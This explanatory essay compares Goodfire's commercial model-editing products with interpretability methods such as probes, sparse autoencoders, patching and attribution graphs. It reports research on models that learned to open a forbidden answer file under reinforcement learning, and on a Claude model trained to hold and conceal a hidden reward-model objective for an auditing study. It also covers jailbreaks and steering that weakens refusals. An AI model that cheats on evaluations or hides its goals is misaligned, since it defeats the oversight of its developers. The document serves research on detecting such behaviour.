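# Commercial tools for editing the internals of AI models, compared with research methods for observing them

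## Observing and editing: the basic concepts

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its developers can print every number it contains and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out by observing the network. Since 2024 a few companies, most prominently the San Francisco start-up Goodfire, have offered tools that use such observations to change the model itself. The dispute over these tools is about whether the changes work outside the demonstrations, and whether changing a model this way ruins the methods for observing it.

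One experiment from July 2026 involved both observing and editing. In *A global workspace in language models*, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. To observe the computation, the researchers used a method that matches patterns of internal activity to words, and they found the pattern for "spider" active partway through. They then edited the computation by replacing that pattern with the one for "ant", and the model answered "6".

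The swap was a check on the observation, because a pattern can accompany a computation without contributing to it, much as a scoreboard follows a game (the comparison is Anthropic's). The quickest way to find out whether a pattern contributes is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's researchers had done the same a year earlier, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal concept "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento".

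Researchers in these experiments edit a model to learn how it works, while commercial tools use that kind of knowledge to change how a model behaves. In the 2024 press release for its first funding round, Goodfire promised developers "precise controls to steer model output" and compared the product to brain surgery. Its later essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, sets out a plan to use interpretability during training to decide what a model learns from each example. The researcher who swaps Texas for California can discard the altered model after seeing the result, but a customer who suppresses a model's flattery wants it to flatter less next month, in conversations that nobody has inspected. Commercial tools therefore need different evidence, because one well-chosen prompt can reveal a mechanism but cannot establish that a product works. A working edit also does not prove that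 anyone understood the mechanism. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a test score may have been found by search.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, and the last layer produces the next token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

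Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations change with each token, so a question about spiders and a question about ants produce different activations from the same weights.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit the model to a task or style. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

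A model's weights determine its activations, so changing the weights changes the activations too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases the activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject.

Researchers first looked for one neuron per concept, such as "cat", but mostly found that concepts were represented by combinations of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts this with a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Ten neurons form 45 such pairs, so pairs can represent many more concepts than single neurons can. The single-neuron view has recently regained some defenders, including Nick Cammarata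 of Goodfire, who argues that most neurons in large language models have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, a review of his claim and the reactions to it, treats the work as important but some of the excitement as overdone.

The standard description is geometric. Treat the activations of a layer as a point in a space with one axis per neuron; a concept is then a direction in that space. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the direction for "cat" is (0.8, 0, 0.6), an arrow of length 1. On some sentence the three activations are (2, 5, 1). To measure how much "cat" they contain, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products:

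(2 × 0.8) + (5 × 0) + (1 × 0.6) = 2.2

This sum is the dot product. Because the arrow has length 1, the sum is also the projection of the activations onto the direction, which is how far they extend along it. A second sentence with activations (0.5, 5, 0) gives only 0.4. The middle neuron is the most active in both sentences, but it doesn't affect either sum because the "cat" direction gives it a weight of zero.

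An observer only reads the point's projection on the "cat" direction, which is 2.2. An editor also subtracts 2.2 times that direction, which leaves (0.24, 5, −0.32), a point whose projection on "cat" is zero. The later layers then compute from the new point.

Researchers compute directions in real models by averaging activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel a given emotion. They used 171 emotion words and collected twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each word. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result for "afraid" is roughly the difference between the "afraid" stories and the rest.

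The team then used these directions both to observe the model and to edit it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example of observation in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol. As the stated dose climbs towards dangerous levels, the projection on "afraid" rises and the projection on "calm" falls. To test editing, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and computed an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each activity. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

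Two other common tools are the probe and the sparse autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one concept in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list.

### Four places to edit a model

The spider swap changed activations while the model was running. Researchers call this steering. It does not change the weights, so the model behaves as it did before once the intervention stops.

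A weight edit changes some of a trained model's stored numbers, called weights, without ordinary retraining. The edit can be very small. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a case where one language model changed 131,072 of another's 0.8 billion weights, about 0.016 per cent, and raised the edited model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

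Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Harry Booth in TIME (November 2026), describes such an experiment at Goodfire. Researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open it almost every time. When the researchers lowered the reward whenever a probe detected cheating, the rate fell to near zero.

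Earlier still, developers can choose the training data or architecture with the network's internals in mind. For example, Anthropic suggests adding texts that depict composure under pressure to the pre-training data, because the emotion directions seem to originate in that data.

| Place of the edit | What it changes | Does it last? | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at run time (steering) | Numbers the model computes for the current input | Only while someone applies it | The internals of the running model |
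| Weights of a finished model | Some of the stored numbers | Yes, though later training may weaken it | Permission to read and overwrite the weights |
| Training signal | The reward or correction that moves the weights | Yes, in the resulting weights, with the same caveat | The weights, the activations and the training process |
| Training data or architecture | What the model learns from, or how its parts connect | Yes, as part of the resulting model | Control of training, often from the start |

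### Who holds the weights

A chat window does not give users access to a model's weights or activations. Most of the best-known models are closed, so customers send text to the developer's servers and receive text back, while the weights and activations stay on the servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, record its activations and overwrite its parameters.

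Anthropic could perform the spider swap on Claude because it has Claude's weights. The interactive public demonstration it arranged runs on open-weight models instead. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an early steering tool that the company built on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

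Customers of a closed model mostly cannot use these tools unless the developer exposes a control. Fine-tuning on a customer's own data, where the developer offers it, changes the weights, but the customer cannot see which ones change or aim the change at a chosen direction. The likely buyers are firms that run open-weight models and laboratories that train their own.

The same barrier limits the evidence, because outsiders test edits on the models they can open, which tend to be smaller than the leading ones. Booth reports that Goodfire had tried its training method only on models about one three-hundredth the size of frontier systems. For evidence about the largest closed models, the public depends on what their developers choose to publish.

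### When an edit generalises

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) defines network editing as changing a trained network's behaviour on a specific input or concept "while leaving the rest intact". Engineers therefore need to check both that the intended change worked and that nothing else changed. An edit generalises if the intended change holds on inputs, tasks and wordings other than those used to make it. Suppose a firm moves its head office from Bristol to Leeds and edits a model to reflect the move. The model now answers "Leeds" to the question that the engineers used. Five tests show how well the edit worked beyond that question.

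A customer may word a question in a new way, for example by asking where to post a letter to the firm's head office. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had strong language models write a task into the weights of weaker ones, so that the weaker models performed it with no examples in the prompt. The edited models were as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but their accuracy dropped when the wording changed. This may be partly because the sparsest edits were in units that respond to the format of the prompt.

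*Related facts or tasks.* If the head office is in Leeds, it is also in Yorkshire. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, a term from the literature that *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) draws on. Some edits spread this way. When Anthropic swapped "France" for "China" inside Claude, a single intervention changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency. In Goodfire's experiment, the effect of penalising cheating on mathematics carried over to chess. The model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time, and the model trained with it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. But an edit can change the answer to every question put to the model and still leave a related behaviour unchanged. After a swap of "Spanish" for "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage and Victor Hugo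 as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

An edit should leave *unrelated abilities*, such as arithmetic, as good as before. Any unintended change is called an off-target effect. A common check is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and Skianis and Likas found that their edits usually left it unchanged. But checking fluency alone can miss serious damage. When Anthropic deleted the most active of the word-linked patterns throughout Claude's processing, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

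An edit that holds for one answer may fail after fifty exchanges in a conversation, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input and small deviations can accumulate. There is little evidence on this. Goodfire itself lists long model outputs among the unsolved problems of interpretability and says researchers have done little work on them. It cites the randomness of the output, the number of possible continuations and the volume of material to interpret.

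*Survival under further training.* Developers keep training their models after an edit, usually for unrelated reasons. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning weakened edited facts in three older open models, GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, destroyed markedly more of the edits than LoRA and DoRA, which train only a small number of weights. Fine-tuning on unrelated data also made some failed edits start to work.

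Replacing the model disrupts edits even more. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) copied a fixed set of weight changes from one network to other, separately trained networks, and the gain did not carry over. The gain returned when they reran the program that had computed the changes, using each new network's own weights. A firm that switches to a newly trained model should therefore expect to redo its edits.

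## How researchers observe model internals, and what counts as proof

Before every edit described so far, researchers observed a pattern of activations and took it to stand for "spider", "Texas" or cheating. Whether it makes sense to edit that pattern depends on how much they have shown about it.

Researchers can make three claims about a concept, each harder to establish than the one before. A concept is *readable* if someone can tell from the activations whether it is present. The model *uses* the concept if its answer depends on it, so removing it from the activations spoils the answer. The concept is *sufficient to change the output* if adding it, and changing nothing else, produces the predicted answer. In Anthropic's spider experiment, finding the pattern showed only that the concept was readable. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer as predicted, which showed that Claude also used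 the concept and that the swap was sufficient. If Claude had still answered 8, "spider" would have been just as readable, but there would have been no point in editing it.

| Instrument | What researchers supply | What they get | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, with a label for each example | A score for one chosen concept | The concept is readable |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | A long list of features, and which ones are active | The features are readable |
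| Activation patching | Two prompts that differ in one respect | The change in the answer when an activation moves from one prompt to the other | The model uses the activation, or it is sufficient, on those prompts |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and the model's answer | A diagram of the features that contributed | A hypothesis about use, for patching to test |

### Linear probes

To build a probe, researchers need labelled examples, such as prompts that ask for something harmful and prompts that don't. They run the model on each one and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt. An algorithm then searches for a direction *w* and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. For a new prompt with activations *x*, the probe computes

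p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w·x is the dot product from the previous section and the rest of the formula squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The two sentences in the "cat" example had dot products of 2.2 and 0.4. With *b* set to −1.3, the probe gives them probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

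Probes take little compute, and some are very accurate. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts. They tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals) absent from the training data. Some test prompts were harmless but looked harmful, because they contained a harmful request and asked the model only to list synonyms for its key words. The linear probes were nearly perfect even on these prompts.

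A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be the concept its makers intended. The DeepMind team noticed that its harmful and harmless training prompts also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting brackets, so the team made the formatting uniform.

Even a probe that has found the right concept cannot show that the model uses it. Activations contain a lot of information that later layers don't use. A probe might recover the number of words in a question about the capital of France, although the answer doesn't depend on that number. Also, *w* is only the direction that best separates the examples, and the model may compute with a different one. In the online discussion of DeepMind's results, one researcher reported from earlier experiments that linear probes classified well but that their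 directions were useless for steering or for removing a concept. In those experiments, subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of the other gave a direction that worked for both classifying and steering. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion directions in a similar way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a list of features without labels, so it might find some that no one expected.

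It has two halves. The encoder takes a layer's activations *x* and computes a strength *z* for every feature on the list, which may have more than 100,000 entries. Nearly all of these strengths have to be zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction *x̂* of the original activations. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

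‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The left-hand term measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The right-hand term grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. A newer design, TopK, drops the right-hand term and keeps only the *k* strongest features. After training, people or another language model read the texts on which a feature is most active and describe the feature.

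The reconstruction is never exact. The remainder, *x* − *x̂*, contains whatever the features miss, so someone who looks only at the features won't see it. Smith and colleagues tested how much this matters by training linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations. These probes did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

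A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

Nobody has such an answer key for a real language model, but researchers can at least check whether two SAEs agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in another, and counted the two as the same if both their encoder and decoder directions were close (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means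 identical). Only 30 per cent of features matched between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, the SAEs had fewer features and 42 per cent matched. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unmatched features made sense. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where the feature would be active. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Longer training increased the overlap, and longer feature lists reduced it. An older design that uses the λ penalty was more stable than TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that its list of features should not be taken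 for the complete set of concepts the model uses. A developer who turns down a feature labelled "flattery" is therefore relying on a definition of flattery that came from one training run.

### Do the features beat simpler tools?

An imperfect list of features could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on only those features. They compared it with five standard methods that used the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google.

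The researchers expected the features to help most when the data were poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much more common than the other, or randomly flipped up to half of the labels. For eight tasks they changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

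For most of these conditions, the team imagined a practitioner who tries every method on spare data and keeps the best one, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse on average. Adding SAE probes produced no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. For wrong labels and changed prompts, the spare data would have misled the practitioner, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with ordinary logistic regression, the method behind the formula above. The SAE probe did no better with wrong labels and often did worse on changed prompts. The features could also reflect accidental patterns. One of the eight features that best separated sentences containing "living room" from the rest was for objects and materials in scientific experiments.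 In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

DeepMind's results on harmful intent support the same conclusion. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool; an SAE had exposed the problem with the brackets.

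Marks disputes what these experiments prove. He argues that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might still do no better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that he would have accepted a slightly worse result, but that a gap this large means the features didn't capture the right concept. Marks is right that classification is an indirect test of an SAE. But Nanda's point is more worrying for someone who wants to edit a model, because if a feature labelled "harmful intent" doesn't activate on harmful prompts that a simple probe detects, editing that feature will probably not work on those prompts either.

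### Activation patching

Probes and SAEs don't change the model's computation, so they can't show what the model uses. Activation patching can, because it changes one part of the computation and measures the effect on the answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model computes which state a city is in. She runs the model on two prompts that differ in one word, one asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and the other for the capital of the state that contains Oakland, and saves the activations. Then she runs the Dallas prompt again, but replaces the activations at one layer and one token with those from the Oakland prompt and lets the model finish.

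To measure the effect, she might subtract the model's score for "Sacramento" from its score for "Austin". Suppose the difference is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Oakland prompt and −2 on the patched run. The patch has moved the difference from 4 to −2, which is 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75 per cent. She can repeat this at every layer and token to map where the information about the state travels.

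The score for "Austin" fell, which is evidence that the model was using the activations she overwrote. The score for "Sacramento" rose, which is evidence that the new activations were enough to introduce a different state. She can patch a whole layer, a single neuron or just the component along one direction, as Anthropic did with "spider". Steering can serve as a similar test.

The result holds for the prompts she tried. If nothing changes, that may only mean that another part of the network supplies the same information. If something changes, the mixture of Dallas and Oakland activations may be one that ordinary text would never produce, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

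Patching is also slow because each component needs its own run. Researchers often estimate the effects instead, by multiplying the answer's sensitivity to a tiny change in each activation by the size of the actual change. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of individual neurons in the small model Gemma-2-2B, found that this estimate was good at picking out candidates but overestimated the effect of larger changes. Researchers therefore still need to patch the candidates to measure their actual effects.

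### Attribution graphs

A large model has far too many components for researchers to patch every one to find the few that matter. In 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that narrows the search for those components one model answer at a time.

Researchers first train a network of sparse features, a relative of the SAE, to replace part of the model by reproducing what its neurons compute from their input. They run a prompt through this network and note which features are active. They then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final answer, and discard the weak contributions. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and contributions as arrows. For the Dallas question, the arrows run from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas", together with features for state capitals, to "Austin".

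The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so the graph has to include the leftover error, which nobody can interpret. An arrow between two features may also come from the substitute and correspond to nothing in the original model. That is why Anthropic then swapped "Texas" for "California" in Claude itself, which is much better evidence than the graph. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic conceded that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

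### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can't easily test whether these instruments would uncover something a model's developers don't already know, because on a real model nobody can check the answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues got around this by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret aim and asking four teams to find it.

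The aim concerned reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents that described reward models as having 52 strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. They then rewarded Claude for satisfying 47 of them. Claude began to satisfy the other five as well, so it had learned to satisfy reward models' supposed preferences in general, not just the 47 it was rewarded for. Finally, they trained Claude not to admit this aim.

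| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Found the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

One researcher using an SAE got the fastest result. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that were active on it. After almost 200 features, the researcher found one for biases in reward models, which was most active on the invented documents. The team without SAEs succeeded by starting the model's reply with a phrase about what it should remember not to mention, letting it continue, and searching the training data for the suspicious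 terms that came up.

Although the hours appear to favour the SAE, its success with the fastest researcher's sentence does not prove that it had exposed hidden knowledge. Marks and colleagues later typed the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and had no access to Claude, and one of the invented documents came 20th. The SAE may also have simply matched one text about misbehaving AI with another.

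The SAE did better than the search in other cases. It could start from a conversation in which Claude slipped chocolate into a recipe. Nothing in that text mentions reward models, and the search mostly failed on it. In 100 ordinary chats, two features for reward-model bias were active more than 90 per cent of the time on the marker that opens Claude's reply.

The team also turned features up and down to see which ones affected the odd behaviour. Large changes did single out the features for reward-model bias, but the effect was often the opposite of what was expected. For some of the preferences, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone who found the right feature and turned it down to suppress the behaviour might therefore have made it more likely.

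The auditors had two advantages. The training data stated the aim in about one document in 10,000, and the SAE had learned its features from the same data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) removed the second advantage in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* by rebuilding the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from Goodfire that had never processed the invented documents. One feature was active just where the model did things that reward models supposedly score highly, such as adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual meaning would hardly have led anyone to suspect reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an audit team.

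### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) judged the neuron a poor unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In the standard example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

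Nick Cammarata had helped spread this explanation, but in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as a working hypothesis, he argued that it was a misreading. He says the famous neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car. He thinks that neurons mostly group related things, and that the groups look arbitrary because they grow in steps. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, one of his examples is a neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and so to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

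His most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. News reports compare this with a figure of about 2 per cent from his earlier work at OpenAI. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison doesn't show that the field has gone from understanding almost nothing to understanding almost everything.

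*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. This standard is demanding because a neuron can have an obvious main function while its activity still varies for many other reasons. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an easier standard, which a neuron meets if a person can quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates it.

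| What counted as an understandable neuron | Network | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A short explanation captures over half of the variation in its activity | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | Anthropic's test models | 35%, or 60% after a change of architecture |
| It has one main meaning, judged with the help of current AI tools | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | About 70% |
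| It has one main job, with each sign counted separately | Qwen3-32B | About 90% |

The 70 per cent figure for GPT-2 XL, from *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, allows the fairest comparison because the same network scored 1.7 per cent in 2023. The neurons haven't changed, so the rise must be due partly to better tools and partly to an easier test. The published figures don't separate the two. Cammarata has a cleaner comparison for image models. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later improvements to the architecture, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

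Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures of meanings. He also doubts that knowing each neuron's main function would reveal what neurons do together. For example, he suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active along with a neuron for socks. Similarly, even if each neuron had a recognisable function, the network could still use combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is the definition of superposition.

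In Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) claim that neurons are sparse (only a few matter for any given token), predictable and possible to describe concisely. They tested this on one Qwen model, which sends each token through a few specialised subnetworks. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the subnetworks chosen for a token, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

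A little-known blogger, inneratom-ai (2026), then repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error and counting the neurons it needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Nobody has reviewed this result, though others can easily repeat it on the same public models. If it holds, following a model's computation neuron by neuron means examining more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easier to understand.

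The choice of test prompts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that researchers took up interpretability largely to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may be harder to describe in those situations.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used a different unit of analysis, combinations of activations linked to words that the model could say. They swapped and deleted these combinations in Claude, which gave evidence that the model uses them. A description of when a neuron fires can't provide that evidence. But Claude still wrote fluent Spanish after the researchers replaced the combination for "Spanish" with the one for "French", so a combination that passes a causal test on one task may play no part in another.

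## What the commercial products offer and claim

Goodfire has sold two main products. Ember, launched in December 2024, let developers turn SAE features up and down in a model on Goodfire's servers. Silico, which opened for early access on 30 April 2026, gives customers AI agents that run experiments on the customers' own models. Ember's users had to trust Goodfire's list of features, although Paulo and Belrose found that such lists change from one training run to the next. Silico's users also have to trust an agent to choose the instrument, run the test and interpret the result.

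### Ember

A developer's program sent text and instructions to Ember, and Goodfire's servers ran the model and sent back the answer. The service offered two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had already trained a sparse autoencoder on each, so developers could edit activations without renting hardware or training anything. Goodfire announced Ember as the first hosted service of its kind. It named among its early partners the Japanese internet company Rakuten, and Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI systems for faulty or dangerous behaviour.

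A developer who wanted shorter answers could look for a feature such as "conciseness" and set its strength herself, but a model of that size has so many features that the right ones were hard to find. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, a function called Auto Steer took a short prompt, picked the features, set their strengths and returned edits that her program could apply directly.

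Developers could also make an edit conditional. In Goodfire's main safety example, a program checked for a pattern of features typical of jailbreaks and turned up the model's refusal feature only when it found one. Strengthening that feature permanently might have made the model refuse harmless requests too. Goodfire tested the conditional edit on jailbreak prompts from a public dataset, StrongREJECT, and claimed a drastic gain in robustness "without affecting performance, latency or cost". However, a jailbreak that doesn't produce the pattern still reaches the unedited model.

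Some of Ember's uses involved no editing. Goodfire built a classifier that judged the sentiment of financial texts from three features, "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75 per cent of the time. It's hard to judge that result until someone runs an ordinary probe on the same texts. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE features with ordinary probes on other tasks, the SAE features did badly.

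A tool that can strengthen a model's refusals can also weaken them. Goodfire wrote in *Our approach to safety* that it had removed features for dangerous, explicit or malicious content from its service, and that it filtered users' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to study the removed features.

Goodfire reportedly withdrew Ember's demo and API in February 2026. Customers who relied on their edits lost them when the service closed, which is a practical drawback of hosted steering. However, Goodfire had released the SAEs for both models, and anyone with the hardware can use them with Llama's public weights, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. In *Thinking in Silico*, a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, recalled that users of the "old Ember demo" had to find a moderate steering strength,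 because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish.

### Silico

A Silico customer supplies a model and a question, such as why the model fails on certain inputs. AI agents then form hypotheses, write and run code for experiments, and try to disprove their own results. Balsam wants users to feel like the head of a laboratory with a hundred graduate students. Users can give the agents a large question and leave them working for a day or two, or follow each step and inspect the code behind a result. They can also publish a project for others to copy and take in a new direction.

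The agents run on language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers could give a general coding agent the same task, so Goodfire has to offer something more. Balsam points to its infrastructure, which can train and inspect models with more than a trillion parameters, and to the instructions its researchers wrote by hand to teach the agents which experiments are worth running. He says that users consistently praise this "research taste", but that Goodfire still hopes to find ways to measure it.

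Ember could change only activations, whereas Silico's agents can work on any of the four places where an edit is possible. Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, says customers can change "the training distribution, objective, or architecture". AInauten's *Goodfire launches Silico*, a digest of MIT Technology Review's launch report, presents adjusting a model's parameters during training as the main ability. All of these edits require access to the weights, so a firm that rents a closed model cannot use Silico to edit it.

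Customers first had to apply for Silico through the form in Goodfire's *Request early access to Silico*, which asked for a company name and what the applicant hoped to achieve. By August 2026, Goodfire was selling a subscription at $1,000 a month. In an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz gives this as the price per seat for enterprise customers, but the episode notes list it as the individual subscription, so it is unclear what a company would pay. The notes also mention a half-price offer for the first two months and grants for researchers in the life sciences and AI safety. Verdantix describes a download for individual researchers on macOS and an enterprise version that runs on a team's own infrastructure.

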